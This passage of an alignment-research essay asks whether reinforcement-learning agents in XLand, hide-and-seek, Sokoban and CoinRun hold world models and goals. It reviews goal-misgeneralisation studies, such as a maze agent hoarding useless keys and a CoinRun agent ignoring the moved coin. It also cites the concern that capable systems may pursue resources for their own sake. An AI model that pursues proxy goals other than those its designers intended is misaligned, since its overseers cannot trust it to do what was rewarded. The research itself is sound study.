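The XLand agents fit the theorem better because they receive a new goal in each game, often with alternatives joined by "or". They too see only part of their world, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to such cases. A more serious problem is that XLand goals can't require one thing and then another. The theorem gives no useful bound without goals that specify such a sequence, even if an agent needs many steps to satisfy a goal.

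An agent could have a complete world model and still lack a concept of blocking. The model could consist of millions of separate predictions about where agents and boxes will end up. Together, these predictions would imply every fact about blocked doorways, but the network might have no single signal for "blocked" that it could reuse in a new task.

Researchers use interventions to look for such a signal, but Richens and colleagues question these too. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its internal picture of the world already assumes that it has a causal model, so using the adaptation to prove that it has one risks circular reasoning. The concern is fair if researchers take the adaptation for granted. Bush and colleagues tested whether their Sokoban agent would adapt, and it could have failed.

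### Blocking as a means and as a goal

An agent can represent blocking without valuing it, just as a person can understand locks without caring whether a particular door is locked. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight, so a barricade is useful to them only as long as it helps them stay hidden.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They add that, on a strict reading of "consistently", the policy must pursue an outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else. To test whether barricades are a goal in this sense, a researcher has to put the hider in a situation where barricades don't help it with anything else.

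In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move through a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth collecting every key.

The researchers then reversed the ratio of keys to chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. It had apparently learned to pursue keys, even though their only use was to open chests.

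An agent's behaviour reveals its goal only in some mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that wants only chests with one that also wants keys. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two usually behave much the same. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that also wants keys makes long detours. A high score in mazes with few keys and many chests is therefore poor evidence of what an agent is pursuing.

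Langosco and colleagues call such cases goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. In another of their games, CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it.

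CoinRun also shows that it matters which network researchers examine, because the agent's critic and policy learned different things. The critic gave high values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But the policy had learned to move right, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A hider's critic could likewise give high values to closed doorways even if the policy was following some other rule.

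"Move right" sounds more like a habit than a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell the two apart by asking which kind of explanation better predicts an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first line adds up how likely the path would be for agents pursuing each possible reward R, and the second does the same for simple programs d that have no goal. The weights η are how plausible each R or d is before the path is observed. If the first total is larger, the agent counts as goal-directed.

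In a small grid world, researchers calculated a 99.99% probability that a path was goal-directed when it reliably led to where the goal used to be. The probability was only 7% for a path from a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and that games with several agents don't fit naturally into it, so it would be hard to use on hide-and-seek.

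A simpler test could lock the seeker in a distant room where it can see every box but not the hider. A hider that builds barricades only to stay hidden should stay where it is, and start building if someone unlocks the seeker's door. A hider that builds them out of habit, or as a goal in itself, would fetch the boxes and lose points for being seen. The researcher could then distinguish habit from goal by obstructing the usual path to the doorway. A hider whose goal is to close the doorway should find another path or another box, whereas one following a fixed routine would probably fail.

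### Goals learned without language

These agents all learned what to pursue without words. Ngo and colleagues think that a network trained only by trial and error could plan towards goals if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations. They consider it an open question how far existing networks do this, but cite evidence that such representations can develop. Some navigation agents represented information that helped them plan routes in unfamiliar places, and agents in a simple racing game learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product of training.

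The capture-the-flag agents have also been cited as evidence that networks can represent high-level outcomes. The probes support this, but an agent can represent that a teammate has the flag without pursuing that outcome. The Sokoban agent is better evidence of pursuing a goal, because changing its internal plan changed what it did.

Ngo and colleagues mainly worry about much more capable systems, which would start from pretrained models rather than from scratch. They expect policies to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward. For instance, many tasks require resources, so an agent might learn to pursue resources for their own sake, much as the maze agent pursued keys. Once hiders can build forts, closed doorways are also correlated with reward in most games, so a hider could come to value them for their own sake.

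The variety of training may matter more than language for whether a concept becomes general. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was giving a personal view, discussed XLand in the Alignment Newsletter and offered the rule of thumb "Diversity is all you need". An agent that has only gone to yellow pyramids can specialise in yellow, but one trained with many colours has to learn something that works for new ones. XLand varied both worlds and goals. In hide-and-seek, the goal never changed and fewer than ten strategies emerged, which Shah thinks is why the hide-and-seek agents were hard to fine-tune.

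The CoinRun result fits this explanation well. The comparison between XLand and hide-and-seek is less clear, because the two experiments differed in more than variety.

Shah rejects the idea that the XLand agents learned general strategies for solving problems, and predicts that they would fail in worlds that don't closely resemble XLand. But some readers on alignment forums were impressed by the agents' trial and error, and one expected it to carry over to other simulated worlds after some fine-tuning. Others objected that XLand's physics never changes, so the agents hadn't shown that they could learn how a new world works. Fine-tuning an XLand agent in a different simulator would test both views.

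It is also hard to tell an agent without language what to do with a concept it has learned. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* expects such agents to be hard to align, because people would have to express human values in XLand's limited goal format. The commenter would be less pessimistic if the part of the network that processes goals included a pretrained language model. Much simpler requests are hard to express too. XLand has no predicate for blocking, so nobody could directly ask an agent to block a door, even if it had the concept. People could only give it a goal that blocking the door would help it reach.
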